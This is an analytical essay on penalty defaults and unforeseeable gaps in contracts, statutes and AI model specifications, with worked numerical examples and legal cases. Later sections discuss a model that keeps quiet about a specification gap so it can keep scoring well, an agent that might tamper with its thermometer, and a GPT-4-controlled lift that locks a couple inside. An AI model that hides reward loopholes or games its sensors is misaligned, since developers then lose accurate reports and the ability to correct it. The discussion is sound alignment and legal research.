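In 1900, the company and the contractor could not have written a clause about wireless internet, whatever the penalty for omitting it. Ayres and Gertner recognised this limit in 1989, in footnote 34 of the article that introduced penalty defaults. Their two explanations for gaps, drafting costs and strategic silence, both apply only when at least one party has thought of the contingency. They noted that when nobody has, the choice of default does not affect what the parties write, but they left open which default would be right in such cases.

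The footnote covers only contingencies that every party misses, since a penalty can still make a contractor who knows about radon speak up.

### What a larger penalty changes

Let *p* be the probability of an event *e*, and *L* the specifier's loss if *e* happens and the default applies. Let *w* be her loss if *e* happens and a term she wrote applies, and *c* the cost of writing that term. She writes a term for *e* only if both of these hold:

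- *e* lies within her awareness;
- *p*(*L* − *w*) > *c*.

The second condition means that the term must save her more, in expectation, than it costs to write. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening, the term costs 5 to write, and she loses nothing if she has written it. Under a mild default that costs her 100, the term would save 1 in expectation, so she doesn't write it. Under a harsh default that costs her 1,000, it would save 10, so she does. The term becomes worth writing once the default would cost her more than 500.

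| | Default costs her 100 | Default costs her 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She has conceived of the event | No term, expected loss of 1 | She writes a term for 5 |
| She has not conceived of it | No term, expected loss of 1 | No term, expected loss of 10 |

In the top row, the harsher default costs her an extra 4, and in return the court and the other party learn what she wants. In the bottom row, it adds 9 to her expected loss and nobody learns anything. Raising the penalty to 10,000 would add another 90 with the same result, because *L* appears only in the second condition. (An outside observer has to supply the 1% in the bottom row, since she can't assign odds to something she has never thought of.)

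A heavier penalty may also make her search harder for what she has missed, but this helps only if a search could find it.

The penalty can also drive her out of the market. Suppose the contract is worth 8 to her, and she knows from long experience that surprises of one kind or another cost her about 10 per contract under the harsh default and 1 under the mild one. She would sign only under the mild default. The harsh default would therefore reduce the number of contracts and leave the same gaps in those that remain.

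Once a surprise has happened to somebody, later specifiers can conceive of it, and the top row of the table applies to them. They learn of the possibility from the event, which would be just as visible if the court had treated its first victim gently, so the need to warn others does not justify a harsh ruling. The court only needs to announce clearly that the penalty will apply from now on.

### Clauses for surprises in general

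Ayres and Gertner allowed for one exception. A party who knows that surprises will come can write a *general clause*, which covers unforeseen events by a broad description or a procedure instead of naming them. Their example is a term that sets a reasonable price. A supplier who has been surprised during every long contract can promise to deliver at whatever price is reasonable at the time, without knowing what will disturb the market before then.

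The inequality still applies, with "something we have not thought of" in place of *e*. Suppose 5% of contracts run into a surprise. A general clause costs 5 to write and leaves the supplier with a loss of 300 when a surprise occurs, because a judge has to work out what is reasonable and may get it wrong. If the default would cost her 1,000, the clause saves her 5% of 700, or 35, which is more than the 5 it costs, so she writes it. If the default would cost her 100, she is better off without the clause. So a penalty can lead her to write a term she would otherwise have left out.

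But the court learns little from it, because almost anyone would prefer a reasonable price to a ruinous one. The court could have assumed that preference, as the Uniform Commercial Code already does. Replacing the Code's rule with a penalty would make a great many firms pay 5 each to copy the old rule into their contracts.

The clause is more informative when different drafters choose different procedures. One pair of firms might name an arbitrator, another might tie the price to a published index, and another might let either side cancel. A court can learn from each choice whom the parties trust and which mistakes they would rather risk. The designers of an AI system could likewise tell it to stop and ask whenever its instructions do not seem to fit, or to carry on as cautiously as it can. Because the drafters had no answer to put in such a clause, it gives the interpreter only a way of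 reaching one.

### How far a description can stretch

In a 1992 article, *Contractual Allocations of Unknown Risks*, the law professor George Triantis argued that contracts can allocate every risk through broad terms, and that courts should therefore always enforce those contracts, even when the particular event surprised everyone. *Revisiting the Efficiency Theory of Non-Contemplated Contingencies in Contract Law* (2013) summarises his argument with the example of a shipper and a carrier who may never think of the Suez Canal closing. They can still think of a broader category that includes it, such as a misfortune that stops the ship from reaching port as planned. A carrier that promises delivery at a fixed price takes on the whole category.

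For the question of who pays, this works at any level of breadth. "The carrier bears all extra costs, whatever causes them" mentions no events, yet a judge can apply it to a closed canal, a plague or something without a name. A broad description loses its usefulness when the instruction has to tell somebody what to do. Imagine that the shipper wants to give the captain directions:

| If this happens… | It covers… | What the captain can infer |
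|---|---|---|
| The Suez Canal closes | One event | Sail round Africa |
| A waterway on the usual route closes | A few dozen events | Take the next-best route by sea |
| Something prevents the usual voyage | Closures, wars, sickness on board, a ban on the cargo | Perhaps reroute, perhaps wait, perhaps turn back |
| Anything unexpected happens | Every surprise | Do something sensible |

The category in the second row is still narrow enough for one response to suit nearly all of its members. Members of the category in the third row need different responses, and the captain has to work out which one the shipper would want. The last row covers everything and leaves the whole decision to him. So how broad a clause can be depends on how similar the right responses are across the cases it covers. There is no limit on its breadth when the only response is a payment by the carrier, but when the response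 has to fit the event, the specifier can broaden the clause only as far as she can predict that one response will suit every case.

The same difficulty arises in real contracts over much more ordinary events. Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach* reproduces a dispute over a $12,800 contract for a sign, signed in April 1984. The contract excused the sign company for strikes, fires, floods, earthquakes, acts of God and "other conditions or contingencies beyond its control". Within days, the company's expert sheet-metal worker, who was diabetic, had to go into hospital for an unknown length of time. Read literally, the final phrase covers his illness, along with almost anything else that could go wrong. Courts often read such phrases more narrowly, as covering only things of the same kind as the items listed before them (*ejusdem generis*), and one worker's illness has little in common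 with most of the items listed here. The parties could have intended either reading without thinking about the sheet-metal worker, and their wording doesn't settle which one they wanted.

Even where a broad clause settles who pays, it may not be a good bargain. *Revisiting the Efficiency Theory of Non-Contemplated Contingencies in Contract Law* accepts that parties could allocate every risk, but argues that they may do better under a rule that lets them allocate only the risks they have contemplated. Part of the reason is that people charge a lot for risks they cannot quantify. The article cites an experiment in which Laure Cabantous asked 78 actuaries to price insurance against two risks. One had a 0.2% chance of causing a loss. The other had a chance of either 0.1% or 0.3%, which averages to 0.2%. The actuaries added 35% to the expected loss for the first risk and 78% for the second. On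 a possible loss of 1,000,000, that would mean premiums of 2,700 and 3,560.

Those actuaries knew what the loss was and had two precise figures for its probability. A carrier that takes on "whatever happens" has records of past voyages, from which it can estimate ordinary misfortunes reasonably well but not anything that has never happened. It will charge for the uncertainty or leave it out of the price. Triantis is right that the parties can allocate the risk, but their agreement doesn't show that they had any idea of its size.

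### Greenhouse gases and the Clean Air Act

Legislatures write general clauses too. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for any air pollutant from new cars that, in its administrator's judgment, contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The Act defines an air pollutant broadly, as any air pollution agent, including any physical or chemical substance that enters the outside air. Congress wrote most of this language in the 1960s and 1970s, with smog and soot in mind.

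In 1999, a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused, arguing that Congress had not given it authority over climate change. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the agency. The majority accepted that the Congresses that drafted the provision might not have realised that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. But it reasoned that they understood a rigid statute would soon be obsolete and chose broad words to prevent that. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that this reading would make anything airborne a pollutant.

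These drafters could have conceived of global warming. Scientific advisers had warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and the Act's definition of "welfare" includes effects on climate. But Congress had not addressed the problem, and most of its members had probably never considered it. The case is therefore an example of a general clause covering a problem that its writers did not have in mind but had the concepts to understand. Congress also seems to have chosen the broad wording because it expected science to change, and no penalty was needed to prompt that choice.

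The clause supplied an open category, an official to decide, and a test for that official to apply. It did not limit how much carbon dioxide a car may emit.

Other parts of the same Act worked less well for greenhouse gases. Congress had required permits for factories and other fixed sites that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of site. Those thresholds make sense for soot, but carbon dioxide is emitted in far larger quantities, so a large office building or a school could exceed them. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court noted that applying the thresholds literally would raise the number of sites needing one kind of permit from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. The EPA had tried to avoid this by substituting much higher thresholds, but the Court held that the agency could not rewrite the figures and that greenhouse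 gases alone could not trigger these permit requirements.

The meaning of "air pollutant" had broadened to cover something new, but the "250 tons" figure had not changed. A specifier who broadens one term to allow for surprises must also build flexibility into every number and procedure that depends on that term, and she may not know which ones those are until a surprise happens.

### Clear-statement rules and older statutes

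In *Utility Air*, the Supreme Court also relied on the principle that Congress must speak clearly if it wants to give an agency a decision of great economic and political importance. This is a *clear-statement rule*: courts refuse to read a statute as having a certain effect unless the legislature has said so explicitly. Such a rule can work as an information-forcing default, because a legislature that wants the effect has to write it down. The version for important agency decisions is called the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reports that the Supreme Court first explicitly recognised the doctrine in 2022 and that its origins are contested.

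Courts mostly apply the doctrine to statutes written decades before the 2022 case, *West Virginia v. EPA*. A Cato Institute commentary on that case describes the Court's warning against letting agencies "pour new wine out of old bottles". But if the rule is supposed to affect how Congress writes statutes, it comes too late for these older ones. The *L* in the inequality is the loss the specifier expects when she writes, so raising the penalty in 2022 can't change what a drafter found worth spelling out in 1977, even for a contingency she had thought of.

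In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a statute that was almost fifty years old. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows the president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. In 2025, President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every country. Six of the nine justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Only three of them, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary interpretation.

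The drafters could certainly have conceived of tariffs. Two years before the Act, a lower court had read the same phrase in an earlier statute as permitting a limited tariff that President Nixon had imposed. Congress had also granted tariff powers explicitly in other statutes, usually with a cap or a time limit. The major questions doctrine could have led Congress to be equally explicit in 1977 only if people then knew of such a rule.

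Gorsuch argued that they could have, because the rule is very old. In his concurrence, he traced it to English and American cases about companies, towns and agents who claimed unusual powers under loosely worded instructions. In an 1841 English case, the manager of a mine had borrowed money on the owners' credit to deal with a sudden emergency. The court held that he had no authority to do so because nobody had expressly given it to him. Gorsuch also cited American decisions from 1888 onwards that required government commissions to show clear authority for the large powers they claimed. If drafters in 1977 knew these cases, they had fair warning of the rule.

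His own historical account weakens the argument as applied to that year. He wrote that in the later twentieth century the U.S. Supreme Court tried a very different approach and encouraged claims to delegated power, so that the older principles "may have receded from view for a time". A congressional drafter who read recent cases would have had little reason to fear a strict reading.

Barrett defended the doctrine without assuming that it changes how anyone drafts. She had earlier compared it to a parent handing a babysitter a credit card and telling her to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them on a two-day trip to an amusement park, with a night in a hotel, most people would think she had gone beyond her instructions. The parent neither foresaw the trip nor ruled it out, but the babysitter ought to know what the parent meant. On this view, the doctrine helps a court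 find the most natural reading of a statute in its context. That makes it a best-estimate default, which can apply to a statute of any age. Gorsuch replied that a trip to an amusement park is plainly fun, and that the babysitter is in the wrong only because people who act for others need clear permission for anything extraordinary.

Kagan reached the result by looking at the neighbouring words, as a court might with the sign company's list. The Act combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, making 99 possible actions. She found that none of the other 98 involves raising revenue, so "regulate importation" probably doesn't either. She too was estimating what Congress meant, which requires no penalty.

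A clear-statement rule could still influence statutes that Congress has yet to write. Congress can name a power without foreseeing the occasion for it, so a drafter who wants the president to be able to meet unknown threats with tariffs need only add the word "duties". Gorsuch said that any similarly clear phrase would do. But a statute can name only powers that somebody has thought of. If no drafter can describe the right response to some future emergency, Congress has to rely on a general clause, and the major questions doctrine makes such clauses unreliable. Deacon and Litman argue in *The New Major Questions Doctrine* (2023) that even broad and otherwise unambiguous language may no longer be enough to authorize a policy that the Court considers major. The law professor Thomas McGarity similarly complains that clear-statement rules limit Congress's power to write broad statutes that let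 agencies adapt to changing circumstances.

The government raised this problem in the tariff case. It argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, repeating a point from an earlier case that such statutes exist to let officials respond to unforeseen emergencies. Roberts rejected the exemption in a part of his opinion that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined, warning that officials can use emergencies as a pretext for taking power from Congress. Gorsuch accepted that people draft broadly because no written instrument can anticipate everything that might happen. He still thought courts should read such language strictly, because whoever receives the power will be tempted to exploit it.

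This is a serious reason for strictness, but it has nothing to do with drawing out information, since it would hold even if no drafter ever changed a word in response. A court that refuses to honour general clauses takes away the only terms a specifier can write for a contingency she has not conceived. The court must then justify its refusal by the harm that the refusal prevents.

### Judging which gaps were foreseeable

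A penalty can still prompt the specifier to address gaps it could have foreseen, and to supply a procedure for the rest. An interpreter might therefore apply the harsh default only to foreseeable gaps and treat the others more leniently. But it would have to sort the gaps after the event, when the canal has closed and the closure looks predictable. This hindsight bias leads courts to penalise people for missing things they had no real chance of foreseeing. Courts can also easily make the opposite mistake, because a party that kept quiet on purpose will claim it never thought of the possibility. *Revisiting the Efficiency Theory of Non-Contemplated Contingencies in Contract Law* notes that it may be hard to verify whether parties contemplated an event, and that awareness is a matter of degree.

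Using the earlier numbers, suppose the default costs the specifier 1,000 if the court judges the gap foreseeable and 100 if it does not. She has thought of the event, and she expects the court to recognise this 90% of the time. Her expected loss if the event happens is then 910, which is above the 500 at which a term becomes worth writing. If she expects the court to recognise it only 40% of the time, her expected loss is 460, so she leaves the gap and hopes the court will believe she did not foresee the event. The penalty no longer gives her enough reason to write the term once she puts the court's chance of recognising that she foresaw the event below about 44%.

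The court could compensate for its errors by raising the penalty. At a 40% success rate, a penalty of 1,200 would be enough to make her write the term. But some of that increase falls on people who could not have foreseen the event. If the court wrongly classes their gaps as foreseeable one time in five, a penalty of 1,000 adds 1.8 to their expected loss and a penalty of 1,200 adds 2.2, but neither can make them write a term for an event they cannot foresee.

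A court could avoid this problem by penalising only the lack of any general clause about surprises, since everyone can foresee that there will be some. It then wouldn't have to decide whether anybody could have predicted the canal's closure. But most specifiers would probably copy out a standard clause, and when the canal closed the court would have to decide what that clause required.

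## Using others to widen what the specifier can foresee

The failure argument assumes that the specifier's awareness is fixed, but a heavy penalty for gaps gives her a reason to think longer about the instruction and to ask someone who knows more. If enough searching and asking would reveal any gap, information-forcing defaults would work for unforeseen contingencies, only more slowly and with more effort. Whether they would work depends on what a search can find and on whether people who already see a gap have any reason to mention it.

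### Paying to think before signing

Tirole (2009), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, models parties who know that their contract may be wrong but not how. A buyer and a seller start from a standard design that may not suit the buyer. If it doesn't, another design would, but neither of them has thought of it. Before they sign, the buyer can spend managers' time or lawyers' fees looking for that alternative. If he misses the problem, he discovers it on delivery and has to ask the seller to convert what she has made.

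Suppose the right design is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. There is a 20% chance that the standard design is wrong, in which case it is worth only 60 to the buyer and converting it costs the seller 10. They split the gain from any bargain equally.

Converting a wrong design creates 40 of value at a cost of 10, which leaves 30 to split. The buyer therefore pays the seller 25, which covers her cost of 10 and gives her a profit of 15. Because she expects this extra income, she initially sells the standard design for 76, rather than the 80 she would charge for a design they both knew to be right.

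Now suppose an investigation costing 3 would be certain to reveal the right design whenever the standard one is wrong. It would save the buyer and seller together the conversion cost of 10 one time in five, an expected gain of 2, so it isn't worth doing. But one time in five the buyer would avoid paying 25 and lose only the discount of 4. His expected gain is 4.2, so he investigates. The seller can predict this, and she stops offering the discount because a buyer who has investigated and still wants the standard design has found nothing wrong with it.

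| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| Investigation, which the seller expects | 17 | 20 | 37 |

The buyer would be better off if he could promise not to look. He looks mainly to protect himself from the seller's later profit, which costs them nothing jointly. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2010) likewise find in *Satisficing Contracts* that conflicts between the parties tend to make contracts more complete than is jointly best.

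Parties can also think too little. If conversion costs 38 instead of 10, almost all of the buyer's loss from a wrong design is real waste. An early discovery would save the pair 38 one time in five, which is worth 7.6. The buyer would avoid paying 39 but lose the discount of 4, so the discovery is worth only 7 to him. If the investigation costs 7.3 and the seller does not expect one, the buyer won't investigate. With these numbers, the buyer's incentive to search goes from too strong to too weak as the conversion cost rises past 32.

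A penalty does encourage search in this model. Suppose a court fined every buyer 10 if his design proved wrong. With cheap conversion, the most he would spend on an investigation rises from 4.2 to 6, which encourages more search when search was already wasteful. With expensive conversion, it rises from 7 to 8.8, and he carries out a worthwhile investigation. To tell whether the fine would help, the court would need to know whether conversion was cheap or expensive.

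In Tirole's model, the parties always have some chance of finding the better design if they spend enough. Tirole describes such a contingency as foreseeable, perhaps at a prohibitive cost, and gives the example of a rise in the price of oil. The parties also know how likely the design is to be wrong and how much they stand to lose. The two firms that signed in 1900 had neither figure for wireless internet, and no amount spent on lawyers would have led them to foresee it.

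### Why a party who sees the gap may keep quiet

Sometimes the seller already knows that the standard design is wrong. When conversion is cheap, she earns 20 if she says so before signing, but 31 if she keeps quiet (16 on the sale and 15 on the conversion). She also can't charge for the discovery, because describing the better design gives it away. The economist Kenneth Arrow noticed the same difficulty in selling trade secrets.

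When conversion is expensive, her profit from a later bargain is only 1. She would earn 17 by staying silent and 20 by speaking, so she speaks. In this model, the better-informed party discloses a gap if it mostly causes waste but conceals it if she can exploit it.

In *Hadley*, the default penalized the shipper for staying silent about her unusual loss. Here the silent party is the seller, who profits from the gap in the contract. Penalizing the buyer gives the seller no reason to speak and may even improve the seller's bargaining position.

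### Reading terms against the drafter

Under the doctrine Boardman described, courts read ambiguous policies against the insurer to make it draft more clearly, which puts the burden on the better-informed party. Board and Chung (2022) defend the practice on another ground in *Object-Based Unawareness*.

They assume the insurer is aware of everything a policy could mention. The customer is aware only of his own income, but he knows that the insurer is aware of things he is not. The policy cannot insure his income directly, perhaps because a court could not verify it, so it has to name events in words that may have two reasonable readings. If courts read the policy in the customer's favour, it pays when either reading covers the event. If they read it in the insurer's favour, it pays only when both do.

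When the two sides are equally aware, neither rule is better overall. Suppose a policy covers a "flooded" basement. Everyone would call deep water a flood, but only some people would call a wet floor one. If the customer loses money only when the water is deep, the policy fits his losses better when courts resolve the ambiguity in the insurer's favour. Board and Chung show that every such case has a mirror image in which the opposite rule fits better. Neither rule is better overall even if the customer had merely forgotten about basements, because reading the policy reminds him.

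The result changes when the buyer remains "genuinely clueless" after reading the policy. Pet insurance policies list diseases such as balanoposthitis and tracheobronchitis, which most owners cannot tell apart. An owner can still work out that the insurer will have chosen to cover whichever disease costs it less. If the insurer can always find a disease that will never lead to a payment, the owner should expect to get nothing and should not buy.

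Suppose a policy covers one of two diseases if it is "severe", and the court must decide what "severe" means. The year may go one of two ways, and the owner loses money only in the first.

| Disease named in the policy | Court reads against the insurer | Court reads for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Disease A | Pays in the first case | Never pays |
| Disease B | Pays in both cases | Pays in the second case |

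If courts read the policy in the insurer's favour, the insurer will name disease A and never pay. The owner foresees this and refuses the policy. If courts read it against the insurer, the insurer will still name disease A, but the policy will pay in the case where the owner needs it, so he gets full cover without ever learning what the disease is.

Reading an ambiguous clause against its drafter leaves her fewer ways to write a worthless one. Board and Chung reject the argument, which goes back to Francis Bacon, that this doctrine makes insurers write more precisely. They argue that customers will pay more for a precise policy whichever rule the courts apply. On their account, the doctrine protects the customer without informing him, so it is not an information-forcing default.

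Their model assumes that the customer knows how many contingencies he is unaware of, which they admit is unrealistic. A more important limit for unforeseen contingencies is that the insurer can name only those it is aware of, so interpreting the policy against the insurer cannot produce a clause for a disease that nobody has discovered.

### Pooling what each party has thought of

Pram and Schipper try to get the missing knowledge disclosed. In their procurement example, the first firm has thought only of items a and b. The second has thought only of b and c, which will cost it 38 and 29. In an ordinary sealed auction, the first firm would bid 64 and the second 67. If the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, the first firm gets 67 for a job that will cost it 80 once item c turns up.

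Pram and Schipper's elaboration mechanism goes through these steps instead:

1. Each firm reports the items it has thought of and what each will cost.
2. A mediator combines the lists and announces to both firms that the project involves a, b and c.
3. Each firm fills in the items it had missed. It may add new ones too, but it cannot change what it has already reported. The first firm's total rises to 80. Suppose the second adds 20 for a, for a total of 87.
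4. The mediator and the firms repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody adds anything. The buyer then gives the job to the firm with the lowest total and pays it the second-lowest.

The first firm wins again, but it now receives 87 for work that costs 80. If both firms report honestly, the process takes at most three rounds, and the last only confirms that nobody has anything to add.

The mechanism also has to overcome the temptation to keep quiet. In a second example, two bidders want the same object. The first values it at 2. The second values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if she knew of a use she has never thought of. In an ordinary second-price auction, the first bidder wins and pays 1, for a gain of 1. If he mentioned the extra use, she would outbid him and he would gain nothing.

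The mechanism therefore rewards a participant who reaches the final list before anyone else. The reward equals the most he could have lost by speaking up, which here is 1. The second bidder gets the object and pays 2 for it, plus 1 to the first bidder, so the first bidder does as well as if he had kept quiet. In the procurement version, the buyer pays any reward. Neither firm earns one in the a, b and c example, because each had missed an item. Each still has a reason to report everything, since as far as it can tell its own list is complete.

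The designer of the mechanism may be as unaware as anyone else, so she cannot promise a particular outcome for every case. She can instead promise that the outcome will be efficient given everything the participants have raised by the end, and a court could check afterwards whether she kept that promise. The promise is a general clause, combined with a procedure that makes the participants supply the details.

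Several assumptions make this work:

- **Money can change hands,** and everyone values it in the same straightforward way, so a payment can make up for what a participant loses by speaking.
- **Values are private.** Each firm's costs depend on its own circumstances, and the other firm's figures do not tell it anything about them. Hearing of a new item can still change its estimate.
- **Participants can hide awareness but cannot fake it.** A firm can leave out item c, but it cannot describe an item it has never conceived.

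Another problem with the general version is that the other participants share the cost of the reward, so someone who suspects that the others know more may prefer not to take part. The procurement version avoids this by charging the buyer for the reward.

The process can reveal only items that at least one participant already has in mind. If the project has a fourth item that neither firm has conceived of, the mechanism stops at the same point and looks just as complete. (The model leaves out that, in real meetings, hearing about c can make somebody think of d.) Adding more bidders, or an engineer with wider experience, enlarges the pool of items that can be revealed. A gap is out of reach only if nobody who could join has the concept, and there are far fewer such gaps than gaps that any one specifier misses.

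### Machine tests of written AI specifications

Developers of large language models write documents, known as model specifications or constitutions, that set out how a model should behave, and they use them in training. They can now use other models to search these documents for gaps. The documents leave many conflicts open, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers must then settle them. So a default rule operates here too, though perhaps nobody chose it.

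The largest of these searches is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The models also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, of which the researchers kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently distinct.

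Twelve leading models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, answered the requests. Each answer was then scored from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Models from different companies might disagree only because their makers want different things. So to check whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification, Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against the specification OpenAI had published for them. Three models judged whether each answer complied, and the majority decided. One judge, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested. The researchers were most interested in scenarios where the judges faulted all five answers. If five very different answers all fail, the specification may not allow any answer.

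| Scenarios | Share in which all five models failed |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the five | 5.1% |
| Lowest range of disagreement | 0.7% |
| Highest range of disagreement | 9.7% |

The last two rows come from a separate comparison within the high-disagreement set. In these cases, the researchers found principles that directly contradicted each other and terms open to more than one reading. Where very different answers all passed, they concluded that the specification was too coarse to tell a good answer from a mediocre one.

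These rates depend heavily on the judges. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, and some of their disagreements came from reading the same principle differently. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share in the last row rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. The method is good at showing developers where to look for faults, but less reliable for counting them.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) deals with repairing the wording. In one example, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. After receiving news that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, it locked a couple in the lift to protect them. Later it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good. The wording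 of the first law supported both decisions.

He et al. tried two remedies borrowed from legal practice. One was to rewrite an ambiguous rule repeatedly until interpreters disagreed less about it, much as an agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. The other was to leave the rule alone and tell the interpreters to follow a particular method of reading, as judges follow canons of construction. On 5,000 scenarios from real conversations between people and chatbots, both significantly reduced disagreement among a panel of interpreters. The researchers measured consistency, however, and a panel can agree on a reading the designers would have rejected.

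The gaps that these two projects found were new combinations of familiar concepts. Zhang and colleagues' method guarantees this, because every scenario starts from two values that already have names. Their 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, of which they sampled fewer than 3%. No drafting committee could consider every pair, but its members could understand any one of them once somebody pointed it out. The researchers later let a model describe in its own words which values set the answers apart, but they then assigned each description to the nearest of 26 existing categories, so a truly new value would have ended up under an old heading. The lift case likewise combines a virus, a lockdown and a locked door, all of which Asimov could have written about.

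Machine search therefore makes gaps much easier to foresee when designers already have the relevant concepts but have not combined them. A great many gaps are of this kind, which strengthens the case for penalising designers who leave them open. These results provide no evidence that the same methods can find a gap that designers would need a new concept to understand.

### When the AI sees the gap first

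In these studies, models searched for gaps on behalf of researchers. Stanczak and colleagues treat training as an incomplete contract between a developer and the model, which puts the model in the position of Tirole's seller. The model has to act in situations the specification does not cover, so it may find a gap before its developers do. If the gap lets it score well without doing what they wanted, for example by giving long-winded answers, reporting the gap would lower its score.

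Developers could reward a model for disclosure, as Pram and Schipper reward the first bidder. Cash would mean nothing to most systems, so the reward would have to come through the training score, but the gap may be in how developers calculate that score. The reward would also have to be at least as large as whatever the model could gain by keeping quiet. In the elaboration mechanism, the mediator can work out this amount because everyone understands the new item by the time the payment is due.

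Rewarding a model for reporting gaps also encourages it to report trivial ones. The mechanism relies on firms being unable to describe items they have never thought of, but a language model can generate hundreds of thousands of plausible conflicts between principles. Somebody has to decide which matter, and the judges in the stress test often disagreed.

Board and Chung's result suggests a rule for one part of the problem. Models already help to rewrite the principles that govern other models, and one could eventually draft rules for itself. If it understands the terms better than the people who approve them, those people are in the pet owner's position. They could protect themselves by deciding in advance that any term with two reasonable readings will be given the one that allows the model less freedom. This would reduce the risk of approving a clause that looks like a restriction but never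 restricts anything.

An AI model's disclosure of a gap helps only if the developers understand it. In Tirole's model, describing the better design is enough, because the buyer grasps it at once. The pet owner, by contrast, can read the name of a disease several times and learn nothing. A report that two familiar values conflict is like Tirole's design, and the developers can write a new term the same day. If the report depends on a concept they lack, somebody has to teach it to them first. Until then, they can tell the AI model to stop or to carry on, but they cannot write the missing term.

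## Whether ontological shifts are the gaps no one can foresee

People can foresee some ontological shifts years ahead, and many surprises involve no new concepts. But the argument against information-forcing defaults depends on the assumption that every ontological shift involves concepts the designers lacked, so that no penalty could have made them deal with it beforehand.

### A corridor with one square too many

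*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the standard statement of the problem. An agent's utility function assigns each state of the world a number for how desirable it is. Programmers who write one by hand can only cover states they understand, usually those in the model they gave the agent. If the agent later replaces this model with a better one, the function may not be well defined for the new model's states. If it isn't, the agent can't plan until it has settled what its goal means.

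In one of de Blanc's examples, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function looks like this:

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table has no entry for square 5, and its entry for square 4 is now ambiguous. "Square 4" used to mean both the last square and the fourth from the left, which are now different places. If the agent keeps using the table, it will stop one step short of the end.

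Most people would say that it should go to the end, and de Blanc's proposed procedure for matching the two models gives the same answer. He allows that stopping one step short is just about defensible, since the corridor is longer than expected. The programmers never had to choose between these readings, because in a four-square corridor both lead to the same square.

Other cases have no obvious answer. Suppose the programmers want a room kept at a certain temperature, and they define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, or at all.

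The programmers could avoid the problem by writing the goal in terms of sensor readings, which mean the same thing to the agent whatever model it uses. The agent would then try to make a thermometer read 20 degrees. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the programmers care about the room, and an agent whose goal is only the reading may tamper with the thermometer.

### Making diamond after the physics changes

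The best-known example is in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. It describes an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The article uses this goal because it seems easy to define. If programmers can't specify even this goal so that it still applies when the agent's model of the world changes, they will probably do no better with happiness or fairness.

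Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, like most chemists in 1900. In the agent's model, each carbon atom is an object of type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others. The agent then learns that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. Common sense suggests that the agent should take "carbon" to mean any atom with six protons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and describes it as an open problem.

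Even after a successful rebinding, it's unclear whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts towards the goal. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weighs more, because it has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. Physics can't settle whether it counts, because that depends on what the programmers wanted, and they had no opinion about neutrons.

Trouble is also more likely to come from the agent's model than from new physics. Programmers may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the model. A tutorial version of the article, *ontology identification*, describes programmers who show the agent graphite and diamond through a webcam to see which parts of its model respond. The agent then reorganises its model to save computing power, and the programmers have to start again. According to Arbital, changes of this sort should be expected long before an AI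 system discovers any new physics.

### What designers could foresee about each kind of shift

Shifts differ in how much of the old vocabulary survives. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) discusses simple reduction, multiple realizability (where one old property corresponds to many different underlying arrangements) and incommensurability (where the two vocabularies don't correspond). For the question of foresight, it is more useful to ask what happens to the particular concept in the instruction.

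A new model may only add detail beneath the old categories. Carbon atoms turned out to have nuclei, but they are still carbon atoms. Designers in 1900 could have prepared for this quite well. Physicists had discovered the electron three years earlier, so the designers had reason to think that atoms had parts. They couldn't have defined carbon as atoms with "six protons", but they could have defined it as "whatever this diamond turns out to consist of".

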